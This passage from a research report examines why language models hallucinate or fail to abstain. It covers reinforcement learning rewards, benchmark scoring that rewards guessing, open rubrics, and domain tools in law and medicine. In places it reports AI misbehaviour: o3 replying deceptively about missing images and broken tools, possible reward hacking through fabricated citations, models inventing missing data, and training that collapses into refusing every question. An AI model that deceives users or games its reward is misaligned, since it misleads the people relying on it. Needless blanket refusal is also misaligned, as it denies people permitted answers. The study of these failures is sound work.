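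Experiments only partly support this explanation. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared several methods, including preference training, on four sets of factual questions. When the models had no documents to consult, preference training raised Llama 3.1 8B's average share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 57.8%. Its accuracy fell by more, 11 points, so it also abstained more often. Qwen 2.5 7B hardly changed. When the models had documents, both gave slightly fewer wrong answers after preference training.

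Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested newer models on 2,170 questions about images. They argue that reinforcement learning for helpfulness makes models fabricate details to satisfy a user. They also found that GPT-5.2 hallucinated more than GPT-5.0 and 5.1, and attribute this to an emphasis on complex reasoning. But they compared finished models, which differ in much more than their rewards, so their results cannot establish either cause.

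### Reasoning models and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets on which a model should abstain. Some lack a detail, such as a question that asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. Others rest on a false premise, ask for an opinion or have no known answer. The main measure is recall, the share of these questions on which the model abstains. The benchmark counts more replies as abstention than this report does, including hedges and partial answers that point out what is missing.

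Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. The reasoning models' abstention recall was 24% lower on average, even in mathematics and science, the subjects that reasoning training emphasizes. With a larger reasoning budget, one of them, s1.1, solved more problems but abstained no more often, and on some datasets less often.

The developers of both models used supervised fine-tuning on written-out reasoning, so these results are weaker evidence about reinforcement learning, although they are often cited against it. Tülu 3, a family of models whose developers published a copy after each training stage, provides a better test. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers in mathematics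 and instruction following, reduced abstention. The improvement after preference training is also evidence against the idea that such training always discourages "I don't know", although Tülu 3's preference stage used a direct optimization method without a separate reward model.

The models often detected the problem before they answered. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers, which were still definite. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models have an internal understanding of whether a problem is solvable but do not abstain when it isn't.

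Reasoning can also help a model abstain. In the problem about the erased number, the version that Shi, Zhao and Song trained with unanswerable examples worked through the algebra, found two unknowns, concluded that many lists would fit and answered "I don't know". A model that replied immediately would have had less chance to detect that the problem had no single answer.

The effect also varies between models. Increasing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results on AbstentionBench. On Hu and colleagues' scientist questions, some models also improved greatly and others little or not at all, though that test offered no option to abstain.

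### From o3 to GPT-5

OpenAI released the reasoning model o3 in April 2025. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, OpenAI reported that o3 had higher accuracy than the older o1 (59%, up from 47%) but also a higher hallucination rate (33%, up from 16%). Many readers took the rise in hallucinations as evidence that better reasoning makes models less truthful, despite the gain in accuracy.

OpenAI does not give its formula, but the figures appear to be percentages of all questions. If so, o1 left 37% of the questions unanswered and o3 left 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 answered 29 more than o1, getting 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, but it said that finding the cause would take more research. The difference was smaller on SimpleQA, where the share wrong was 51% for o3 and 44% for o1, with similar accuracy.

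GPT-5 followed in August 2025. The table uses SimpleQA results from OpenAI's system card, for which OpenAI re-tested the older models. These results are for models without web search. The last column gives the hallucination rate as AA-Omniscience defines it.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Neither | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 89% |
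| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 99% |
| GPT-5 thinking mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 33% |

The small model changed far more than the large one. It declined to answer about half the questions, but its accuracy was only two points below o4-mini's, so nearly all the extra abstentions replaced wrong answers. GPT-5 thinking still guessed on most of the questions it couldn't answer.

Long answers improved more. When models wrote biographies without web search, OpenAI found errors in 24.2% of claims by o3, 3.7% of those by its successor, GPT-5 thinking, and 5.6% of those by GPT-4o, which does not reason before answering. OpenAI trains both o3 and GPT-5 thinking to reason through reinforcement learning, so that method alone cannot explain o3's high error rate.

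OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 thinking on tasks that the model could not complete, such as questions about a missing image or searches with a broken browser, and rewarded it for saying so. The model replied deceptively in 9% of tests with missing images, compared with 87% for o3, and in 11% of tests with broken browsing tools, compared with 61% for o3. On AbstentionBench, whose questions resemble the training tasks less closely, recall rose only from 0.44 to 0.53. OpenAI changed much else between the two models, so the new rewards may not account for all of the improvement.

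The improvement was not steady. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that an October 2025 update answered 52% of SimpleQA questions incorrectly, up from 49% in August, and that its accuracy was two points lower.

### Paying nothing for "I don't know" and charging for errors

A three-valued reward gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. A model with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.4 points on average by answering (0.7 − 0.3), and one with a 30% chance loses 0.4. A model therefore earns more on average by answering than by abstaining when its chance of being right is above one half.

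The same rule emerges when GRPO turns rewards into advantages. Here are three groups of eight sampled answers:

| Group | Average reward | Right answers | Abstentions | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 right, 2 abstentions | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 | none |
| 2 right, 2 abstentions, 4 wrong | −0.25 | +1.51 | +0.30 | −0.90 |
| 2 abstentions, 6 wrong | −0.75 | none | +1.73 | −0.58 |

An abstention gets a positive advantage when wrong answers outnumber right ones in its group, and a negative advantage when right answers outnumber wrong ones. In a group with no right answers, a reward for right answers only would teach the model nothing.

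Wei and colleagues trained models with this three-valued reward on CRAG, a set of factual questions. When Llama could consult documents, its wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4% of questions and its accuracy rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. Training that rewarded only right answers raised accuracy further, to 60.3%, but Llama still answered 39.5% of questions wrong. Compared with that training, the three-valued reward led to about 4 fewer right answers and 20 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

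On questions that almost no method got right, the model abstained 84.5% of the time, while the one trained only for right answers was nearly always wrong. The gains were less complete without documents. Averaged over four question sets, Llama's share of wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, but its accuracy also fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%.

The size of the reward for abstaining also matters. When Wei and colleagues raised it from 0 to 0.5, wrong answers fell by another 3.6 points, but right answers fell by 6.1. Small models can be very sensitive to this reward. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026), which used multiple-choice medical questions, a reward of 0.3 made Granite 3.3 2B abstain on every question. With the same reward, Qwen 3 4B abstained 41% of the time, and its rate of wrong answers fell from 32.5% to 10.3%.

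### When models refuse too much

Gao and colleagues got less favorable results from the three-valued reward on NaturalQuestions. They also tested a reward of their own, KARL.

| Training | Llama: right / abstained / wrong | Qwen: right / abstained / wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7 / 6.0 / 55.3% | 23.0 / 32.5 / 44.5% |
| Right answers only | 56.3 / 0 / 43.7% | 37.0 / 0 / 63.0% |
| Three-valued | 34.9 / 53.6 / 11.5% | 11.9 / 83.0 / 5.1% |
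| KARL | 42.7 / 40.6 / 16.7% | 26.3 / 49.5 / 24.2% |

The three-valued reward made Qwen abstain on 83% of the questions, although it got 37% right when trained to answer everything. Gao and colleagues attribute this to early training, when the model produces many groups of samples that contain only errors and abstentions. These groups all push it towards abstaining. If it comes to abstain on every sample, all rewards are equal and learning stops.

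KARL checks whether any answer in the group is right. If at least one is, the model loses a point for abstaining, just as it does for an error. If none is, abstaining earns a point. In the first stage of training, only right answers are rewarded on half of the data, so that the model explores which questions it can answer before it learns to abstain.

This recovered many correct answers, but it also trains the model to guess, because a single lucky answer in the group means that abstaining is penalized as heavily as an error. Qwen did better with the three-valued reward when wrong answers are subtracted from right ones, scoring 6.8 points per 100 questions compared with 2.1 for KARL. Gao and colleagues prefer KARL because their reliability score also penalizes models that answer too little. Which reward is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Both versions of Qwen also gave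 fewer right answers than the one trained only for accuracy.

*To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the reward in finer steps for models that search the web. The less likely the model is to answer a question correctly, the larger its reward for refusing. A further penalty discourages the model from settling into a single behavior.

Penalizing errors more heavily can make excessive refusal worse. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) traces this to how often the model still tries to answer. If the model answers with probability *p*, the reward's effect on its decision to answer is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 when *p* is one half but only about 0.001 when *p* is 0.001. Developers usually add a second penalty to keep the model close to its earlier version, but the effect of that penalty shrinks by the same factor. Once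 a model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor this penalty does much to make it start again.

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain on every question if answering everything loses points on average and the same parameters control the decision for easy and hard questions, so that errors on hard questions also discourage answers to easy ones. The average reward rises towards zero as the model abstains more often, which can look like successful training.

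Che and colleagues tested this on Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which had to choose between answering and refusing at the start of each reply. They tracked 500 questions that it got right at least 94% of the time when forced to answer. Within ten training updates, its median probability of answering these questions fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. A 7-billion-parameter model, trained only once, also collapsed within ten updates but recovered after more than 6,000. The researchers did not test refusals in free text, and they chose a mix of questions on which always answering would lose points. Wei and colleagues' models may have avoided the collapse because their training questions were easier or came with documents.

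### Rewarding accurate confidence

Che and colleagues propose that the model should answer every question during training and also report its confidence. The developer then sets a threshold below which users see "I don't know". The reward is

*α* × *Y* + 1 − (*Y* − *c*)²,

where *Y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *c* is the stated confidence between 0 and 1, and *α* is the weight on being right. The rest of the formula is a Brier score, which is highest on average when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right. With a 30% chance, a model that reports 30% earns an average of 0.79 from this part, and one that reports 90% earns 0.43.

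If the reward were the Brier score alone, the model could earn a full point by deliberately giving a wrong answer with zero confidence. An honest attempt would earn only 0.79 on average. With *α* = 2, the honest attempt earns 1.39 on average and the deliberate error still earns 1. Che and colleagues prove that any *α* above 1 always gives the model an incentive to improve its accuracy. They note that Damani and colleagues had already trained models with a similar reward in 2025.

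With *α* = 2, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions where its confidence passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%. In one run of the larger model, accuracy ended at 94% and the share above the threshold at 98%. But the researchers used a trained probe to read the confidence from the network's activations. They did not test whether the model could state its confidence reliably in words, which is what a user would see.

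### What comes from the algorithm and what from the reward

Most of the loss of abstention comes from the reward and the training questions. Shi, Zhao and Song trained with the same reinforcement learning algorithm with and without unanswerable problems, and the refusal rate on one test was 85% with them and 8% without. Reinforcement learning isn't necessary for the loss, since the two reasoning models on AbstentionBench became worse at abstaining after supervised fine-tuning. They may have copied the habit of answering anyway from the models that wrote their training examples.

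Other effects do come from reinforcement learning itself, because it can only strengthen replies the model produces. When Gao and colleagues rewarded only right answers throughout the first stage, the model stopped producing "I don't know" replies. A second stage that rewarded abstention could not restore them, because the model never produced one to reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* reports the same difficulty on open-ended questions, where the original model abstained too rarely for the reward to have much effect.

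The algorithm can also change the reward a developer chose. Suppose a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, so the model should answer only when it is at least 82% sure. If seven of eight samples are abstentions and one is wrong, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, and the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65. A 1-point penalty would give exactly the same advantage. Che and colleagues show that once answers become this rare, the model learns to answer whenever it is more than 50% sure, whatever penalty the developer set.

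## How tests that count only right answers reward guessing

Developers choose their own training rewards, but outsiders design most of the public tests that rank their models. Most of these tests, like the simplest training reward, give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else, so they also favor guessing. A model with a 1% chance of being right on each of 1,000 questions would score zero by abstaining and about 10 by guessing, and the roughly 990 false answers would not lower its score.

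Kalai and colleagues prove the general version in their *Nature* paper. If the grader accepts at least one answer, some answer has a chance above zero of being right, whatever the model believes about the question, so abstaining is never the best response. If no answer is acceptable, guessing and abstaining both score zero. They noted in the 2025 version that the proof also covers models with web search. Search reduces the number of questions a model has to guess on, but when it finds nothing useful, a guess still scores at least as well as "I don't know".

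### What a penalty changes

Suppose a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention earns zero. A model with probability *p* of being right earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

by answering. This is above zero when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), so the model should answer only above that threshold.

| Penalty per error (*L*) | Answer only if the chance of being right exceeds | Average score for answering at 60% | Average score for answering at 80% |
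|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | −1.0 |

A test can set the same threshold by paying for abstention. If a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention *t* = *L*/(1 + *L*), then subtracting *t* from every score and dividing by 1 − *t* gives back the penalty version. For *L* = 3, "I don't know" earns 0.75. (The 2025 version misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2.)

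Examiners have long used such penalties, and Kalai and colleagues cite India's JEE, NEET and GATE exams and earlier versions of the American SAT as examples. Students know the rule before they take these exams, but researchers who penalized language models for errors mostly did so without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. They also want the best-known benchmarks to adopt these rubrics, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if all the prominent tests reward guessing.

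When a test doesn't state its penalty for wrong answers, a model suited to a penalty of 1 will guess too much under a penalty of 9, and no imperfect model can be best at both. Stating the penalty makes a single policy best in every case, which is to answer whenever the chance of being right exceeds the threshold for that penalty. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioral calibration. Evaluators can check it by counting right and wrong answers at several thresholds, without asking the model to state a probability.

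### How popular benchmarks treat "I don't know"

To find out how common right-or-wrong scoring is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks in June 2025. Eight came from HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, two leaderboards that combine existing tests. The other two, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam, have their own leaderboards.

| Benchmark | Task | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
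| GPQA, MMLU-Pro | Multiple-choice questions on academic subjects | None |
| MuSR | Multiple-choice reasoning problems | None |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 kinds of difficult task | None |
| MATH (hardest level), Omni-MATH | Competition mathematics | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 expert-level questions | None |
| IFEval | Following precise writing instructions | None |
| SWE-bench | 2,294 software problems from GitHub | None |
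| WildBench | Replies to real user chats, marked from 1 to 10 | Partial |

Even WildBench may favor guessing. Under its grading instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user in a meaningful way scores 3 or 4, while a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations scores 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score lower than a partly invented answer. Kalai and colleagues inferred this from the instructions and did not test how the grader marks such replies.

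Many of these benchmarks also use language models as graders, which sometimes accept long wrong answers, and this rewards bluffing even more. Humanity's Last Exam measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy, but a model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would get a perfect score on that measure.

The survey shows that this kind of scoring was standard, but abstention matters much less on some of these tests than on others. A typical IFEval task asks for a summary of more than 300 words without commas, and a model is unlikely to lack the knowledge to do that. In SWE-bench, unit tests catch a bad repair. When it launched AA-Omniscience, Artificial Analysis (2025) said that an attempt that might fail can be useful in coding, but that a model should never make up factual information. The case for penalties for wrong answers is therefore strongest for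 factual questions, although the tendency to answer can carry over from other tasks. For example, training on solvable mathematics problems made Qwen 2.5 7B less likely to refuse unsolvable ones.

### Two small models on SimpleQA

Kalai and colleagues ran their own SimpleQA comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, which OpenAI's system card calls GPT-5 thinking mini. They first asked the questions alone, then added a note that only correct answers earn credit, so the model should make its best guess.

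| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, plain question | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, plain question | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, asked to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, asked to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini is more accurate than GPT-5-mini, although it gives more than three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of a tenth of a point per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. When both models have to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate, so its lower score on the plain questions came from declining to answer more often, not from having less knowledge.

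GPT-5-mini also seems to have chosen fairly well when to abstain. When it was not asked to guess, about 43% of its answers were right. Asking it to guess led it to answer roughly another 62% of the questions, but its accuracy rose by 5.8 points, so only about 9% of the extra answers were right.

### A repair that lowers accuracy

In their main experiment, Kalai and colleagues tested whether scoring rules would encourage a developer to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucinations. In February 2026, they ran Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions with default settings.

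In the repair, the model answers the question twice, independently. The same model then judges whether the two answers agree. If they do, the system returns the first answer. Otherwise, it returns "I don't know". This works to the extent that the model's guesses vary, so it can't catch an error that the model repeats.

Each cell below gives the average score per question, first without the repair and then with it. The score at *L* = 0 is plain accuracy, and the score at *L* = 1 is the share of questions answered right minus the share answered wrong.

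| Model | Rule not stated, *L* = 0 | Rule not stated, *L* = 1 | Rule stated, *L* = 0 | Rule stated, *L* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

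Without a stated rule, the repair lowered every model's accuracy. The difference between the first two columns is the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, this share fell from about 44% to 14% of questions, while the share of right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see the loss of right answers but not the larger drop in errors, and would reject the repair.

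With the rule stated, the repair improved every model's score at all four penalties tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). Kalai and colleagues conclude that open rubrics consistently encourage developers to adopt the repair.

That conclusion needs some qualification. Abstaining can never raise accuracy, so at *L* = 0 the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead. The small gains in that column come from this choice, and a developer could get them without a stated rule. At *L* = 1, the repair raised every score even when the rule was hidden, and for three of the four models the gain was larger than when the rule was stated. The penalty alone therefore makes this repair worthwhile.

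Stating the rule also lets the same model do well under different penalties. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy without the repair rose from 37% to 46% when the prompt instructed it to guess. Grok 4's score at *L* = 1 rose from 0.02 to 0.22 when the prompt specified how much credit an abstention would earn. Both models could adjust how readily they answered, but the plain question did not prompt them to.

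In all cases but one, the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not abstain enough. At *L* = 3 and *L* = 9, all four models scored below zero without the repair, so answering "I don't know" every time would have scored higher. A negative score at *L* = 3 means that more than a quarter of the answers a model gave were wrong, although the prompt's threshold for answering was 75% confidence. At *L* = 9, it means that more than a tenth were wrong. Hard questions don't explain the negative scores, because a model that judged its chances correctly would have abstained more often.

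### Do the tests cause the guessing?

None of this proves that developers build models that guess because of benchmarks. Kalai and colleagues argue that test scores steer development, but they don't document a case in which a developer rejected a more cautious model because of its score. In OpenAI's web summary, they make the weaker claim that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but set the wrong incentives. OpenAI's release of GPT-5-mini supports the weaker claim, since the model was more reliable than o4-mini but had lower accuracy on SimpleQA.

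The evidence is stronger where the scoring rule is also the training reward, because researchers can change the reward instead of only comparing finished models. When Wei and colleagues penalized errors during reinforcement learning, small models gave far fewer wrong answers to short factual questions.

Nobody has yet shown the same effect for invented citations. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registered predictions before putting 900 questions about law, science and medicine to open models at different stages of training. The fabrication rate rose from 4.8% in base models to 56.7% after further training. Asking for citations raised the rate sharply in the further-trained models but not in the three original base models. Naboulsi also built a simple grader that scored surface features of the citations without checking whether the works existed. It scored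 the further-trained models' answers higher 86% of the time, mainly because they contained more citations.

These results are what we would expect if training had rewarded answers for looking well sourced. But Naboulsi also predicted that fabrication would rise most where it was most tempting, and it did not. Models might also supply citations on request, real or not, simply because they have learned to follow instructions. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", and proving it would require changing the reward during training.

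### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject this explanation entirely. They argue that a transformer only continues patterns in text, so it has no internal representation of the gaps in its knowledge and cannot choose to withhold an answer. In their view, better scoring might change the style of the output, but the model would still invent material wherever its training data was sparse. Their remedy is a "Licensing Oracle", an external program that checks each claim against a structured store of facts and forces the model to abstain if the claim fails. They report that it prevented all false answers in their tests.

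A model can withhold an answer, because "I don't know" is a sequence of tokens. Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce it as a pattern, but deny that the model has any basis for deciding when to do so. GPT-5-mini's results contradict them, because the answers it withheld were much less likely to be right than the ones it gave. Ferrando and colleagues also found familiarity features that influence when small models refuse, which is further evidence of such a basis.

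The critics are right that incentives can't supply missing facts, and the negative scores at *L* = 3 and 9 show how unreliably models still predict whether their answers are correct. An external check avoids that problem only for claims its store of facts covers. The database-and-calculator system that Kalai and colleagues describe has the same limitation.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) takes a more moderate position, treating scoring as one of several things that amplify hallucination. In its account, theoretical limits and flawed data guarantee some errors, and tests and human raters that reward confident answers add more. This position fits the evidence better than either extreme, since pretraining produces false statements before anyone scores an answer.

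The categories of right, wrong and "I don't know" also leave out much of what a careful person would say. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this and would like tests to handle phrases such as "I would guess". Crediting such phrases would not be enough by itself, because models don't yet use them reliably. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often (64.0% of the time), but unhedged answers were still wrong 40.2% of the time.

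Ambiguous questions are also hard to score. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about cellphones may be accurate but useless, and the scoring rule has no category for it. *Wrong with Confidence* included questions that didn't specify what they referred to. When models answered them anyway, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, and only 5.7% of the answers stated an assumption or mentioned the missing context.

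### When nobody states the penalty

People almost never tell a chatbot how sure it should be before it answers. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated rule are closer to ordinary use in this respect. A model might therefore do well on tests with open rubrics and still guess too much in conversation, where it has to work out for itself how serious an error would be.

The harm from a wrong answer varies greatly. Expanding an acronym wrongly is usually harmless, while giving the wrong capacity limit for an elevator could be dangerous. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer, and no answer above a wrong one, but give no numbers. Kalai and colleagues think matching penalties to real harms is impractical, and propose that tests state a range of penalties instead.

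Open rubrics would be most directly useful to businesses that build products on a model. A company that offers a medical service could put a 90% threshold in the system message, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. Testing the model at different thresholds would show whether it follows such an instruction. For general chat, evaluators would still need tests with hidden penalties that reflect the likely harm, and someone would have to set those penalties.

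### Which tests now penalize errors

Some evaluators and developers have adopted error penalties since the 2025 paper. Jackson and colleagues introduced their net score with AA-Omniscience in November 2025, and Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 as reporting the same measure. Developers can report a net score without training on it, so these examples show a change in reporting but not necessarily in training.

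The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely followed ranking, now includes a measure of guessing in its headline score. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, published by Artificial Analysis, describes the current index as a combination of nine tests. AA-Omniscience supplies 15% of the total, with 10% for accuracy and 5% for one minus the hallucination rate. Raschka (2026) gives the same weights for version 5.0, whose scores were available by November 1, 2026.

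These weights are enough to discourage guessing on that test. Suppose a model gets 50 of 100 questions right and skips the rest. It gets 5 index points for accuracy and 5 for a hallucination rate of zero, or 10 of the possible 15. If it guesses on the other 50 and gets 10 of them right, its accuracy rises to 60%, but its hallucination rate rises to 100% because it answered wrongly every question it failed to get right. Its total falls to 6. If all 15 points had depended on accuracy, guessing would have raised its total from 7.5 to 9. If the model guesses on just one of the 50 questions it would have skipped, the guess raises its expected total only if its chance of being right is above one half, the same threshold as with *L* = 1.

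The rest of the index has changed much less. Seven of the other eight tests, which make up 70% of the total, give a failed attempt zero at worst, so a model loses no points by trying. One of them is a selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, half of them knowledge questions. It carries as much weight in the index as accuracy on AA-Omniscience. The eighth test, AA-Briefcase, ranks pieces of office work mainly by comparing them with one another. The index therefore penalizes wrong guesses on one set of factual questions but still rewards lucky guesses on another.

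Artificial Analysis applies a stricter rule in Harvey LAB-AA, a 120-task legal test outside the index. A document that would otherwise pass scores zero if it contains any material hallucination. This discourages a model from adding an invented case to sound work. But a model that can't do the task would also score zero for submitting nothing, so it loses no points by submitting a document full of inventions.

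## Why legal, medical and coding tools still make things up

Companies that sell language models to lawyers, doctors or programmers usually try to reduce hallucination either by fine-tuning the model on texts from the field, so that it stores more of the relevant facts, or by connecting it to a search system, so that it can look them up. Search has clearly helped in some fields, but the evidence that fine-tuning helps is much weaker.

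### Fine-tuning on a field's texts

In *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, Porwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, on questions and answers about a software library called Lamini. The model's pretraining data probably didn't cover this library. The full dataset contained 1,260 question-answer pairs. GPT-4 marked about 82% of the model's answers to the test questions as correct. But these questions closely resembled the training questions, so the model could do well on them without having learned much about the library.

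The researchers then tested 39 of the library's functions and parameters. Twenty-three had names that reveal their purpose, such as "cancel_job", and 16 had names that don't, such as "test_cache". Only the items that passed one test went on to the next.

| Test | Revealing names | Other names |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the function | 20 of 23 passed | 3 of 16 passed |
| Name the function that does a given task | 9 of 20 | 0 of 3 |
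| Pick the function from a list of similar names | 1 of 9 | none left |
| Recognize its likeness to a function in another product | 0 of 1 | none left |

Anyone who reads English can guess what "cancel_job" does without knowing anything about Lamini. The list test was meant to catch such guesses by offering the real name alongside four alternatives from GPT-4 that would have suited the same function. A model that had only worked out the purpose from the name would find all five about equally good. The model chose the wrong name for eight of the nine functions.

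The paper's most striking result, 0% retrieval for functions with uncommon names, rests on only three functions. Porwal and colleagues also trained for only four epochs and adjusted about 1% of the parameters, which matters because models learn new facts slowly. With more training, Kaplan and colleagues got a small model to learn over 90% of its new facts, although it also forgot facts it had learned earlier. So fine-tuning can add facts, but a short run on a company's documents may teach the model to sound like an expert before it learns the facts. The Lamini model wrote answers nearly twice as long as the reference answers and used about 50% more of the library's special terms. When the researchers asked whether the library, which works mainly with text, could also process audio and video, the model answered yes and described how.

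A larger comparison in medicine also gives little reason to trust a specialized model more than a general one. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, tested seven general-purpose models and four medical ones on seven tasks. The median share of answers without hallucinations was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. Medical models such as Google's MedGemma scored between 28.6% and 61.9%. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, scored 87.6%, and more than 97% when the prompt asked it to reason step by step.

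This doesn't establish that medical training makes a model hallucinate more. The models in the two groups differ in much besides medical training, and the medical ones may have been built from weaker base models. A fair test would compare the same model before and after medical fine-tuning.

Kim, Jeong and colleagues also had physicians audit the errors that remained. The physicians traced 64–72% of them to faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, and the team concludes that medical hallucination comes from poor reasoning, not from a lack of knowledge. Part of that conclusion follows from the team's definition, which counts logically inconsistent answers as hallucinations, whereas Fan and colleagues would class many of them as reasoning errors. The distinction hardly matters to a patient, but it affects the remedy, since more medical text would not correct a bad inference.

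### From search to citation

The second repair, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), gives the model documents to work from. The system searches a collection or the web, selects the most promising results and adds their text to the model's prompt. The model then uses that text to write an answer and cites its sources. Each step can fail in a different way.

The search may miss the right document. If the model then faithfully reports an irrelevant one, the reader gets a wrong answer, but Fan and colleagues attribute the error to the search and do not count it as a hallucination. Under this definition, their test can also pass a claim taken accurately from an outdated page, so its results probably leave out some of the harm caused by bad searches.

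Selecting the right passages is especially difficult in law. A passage from an overturned decision matches a lawyer's question as well as it did before the decision was overturned, so ranking passages by similarity doesn't screen it out. Pfefferkorn, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, lists reliance on overturned cases among the errors found in AI-assisted court filings, along with fabricated cases, false quotations and misrepresentations of real cases.

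Even when the system finds the right source, the model may not be able to read it. Fan and colleagues found that models could not open PDF files from the links their searches returned, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. The model may then have only a correct title and a few lines of description. If it writes about the paper's method or results, it has to guess whatever the description leaves out.

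The writing step can fail even when the full text is in the prompt. *Calling the AI bluff*, a September 2026 test by the AI agent marketplace Earn Honest Dollar, used pairs of web pages that differed by one row. One page contained the requested item, such as a current price, and the other did not. Both contained a decoy, such as an old price. Sixteen models received the text of the pages that lacked the item, and they filled it in 70.7% of the time. When the instructions also said to return "null" for anything not on the page and not to guess, the rate fell to 20.2%.

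| Model | Invented items, no warning | Invented items, told not to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14 of 36 | 1 of 36 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 25 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30 of 36 | 6 of 36 |

Each model ran only once, and the margin of error for a result of 5 in 36 runs from 6% to 29%, so the ranking of the models is uncertain, but the added instruction clearly had an effect. In most cases the models could leave the item blank, yet they filled it in unless told not to. Stating the scoring rule on SimpleQA had a similar effect.

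Leading models can also be very good at noticing that something is missing. *HALC-Bench* (Dilmegani, August 2026) asked models 204 questions about a metric that did not exist in a long document. Claude Fable 5, working as an agent, avoided making up evidence for it every time, GPT-5.5 did so 98.1% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 81.4%. The decoys may explain why models did so much worse on the twin pages, since an old price is easy to mistake for the answer to a question about price, but the two tests also differ in other ways.

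Estimates of how often models depart from supplied documents also depend on the detector. Vectara, a company that builds RAG systems, has published such estimates since 2023. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes a second leaderboard that the company later built around a new method, FaithJudge, because existing detectors had limitations. FaithJudge provides a judge model with examples of hallucinations that people have already marked.

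The best-known test of finished RAG products comes from law. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues examined commercial legal research tools. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) gives the tools' hallucination rates as 17–33%. The products may have improved since, but the problem had not disappeared by 2026. The library cites *United States v. Farris*, a federal appeals court decision from that year, as an example.

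### Four fields in one test

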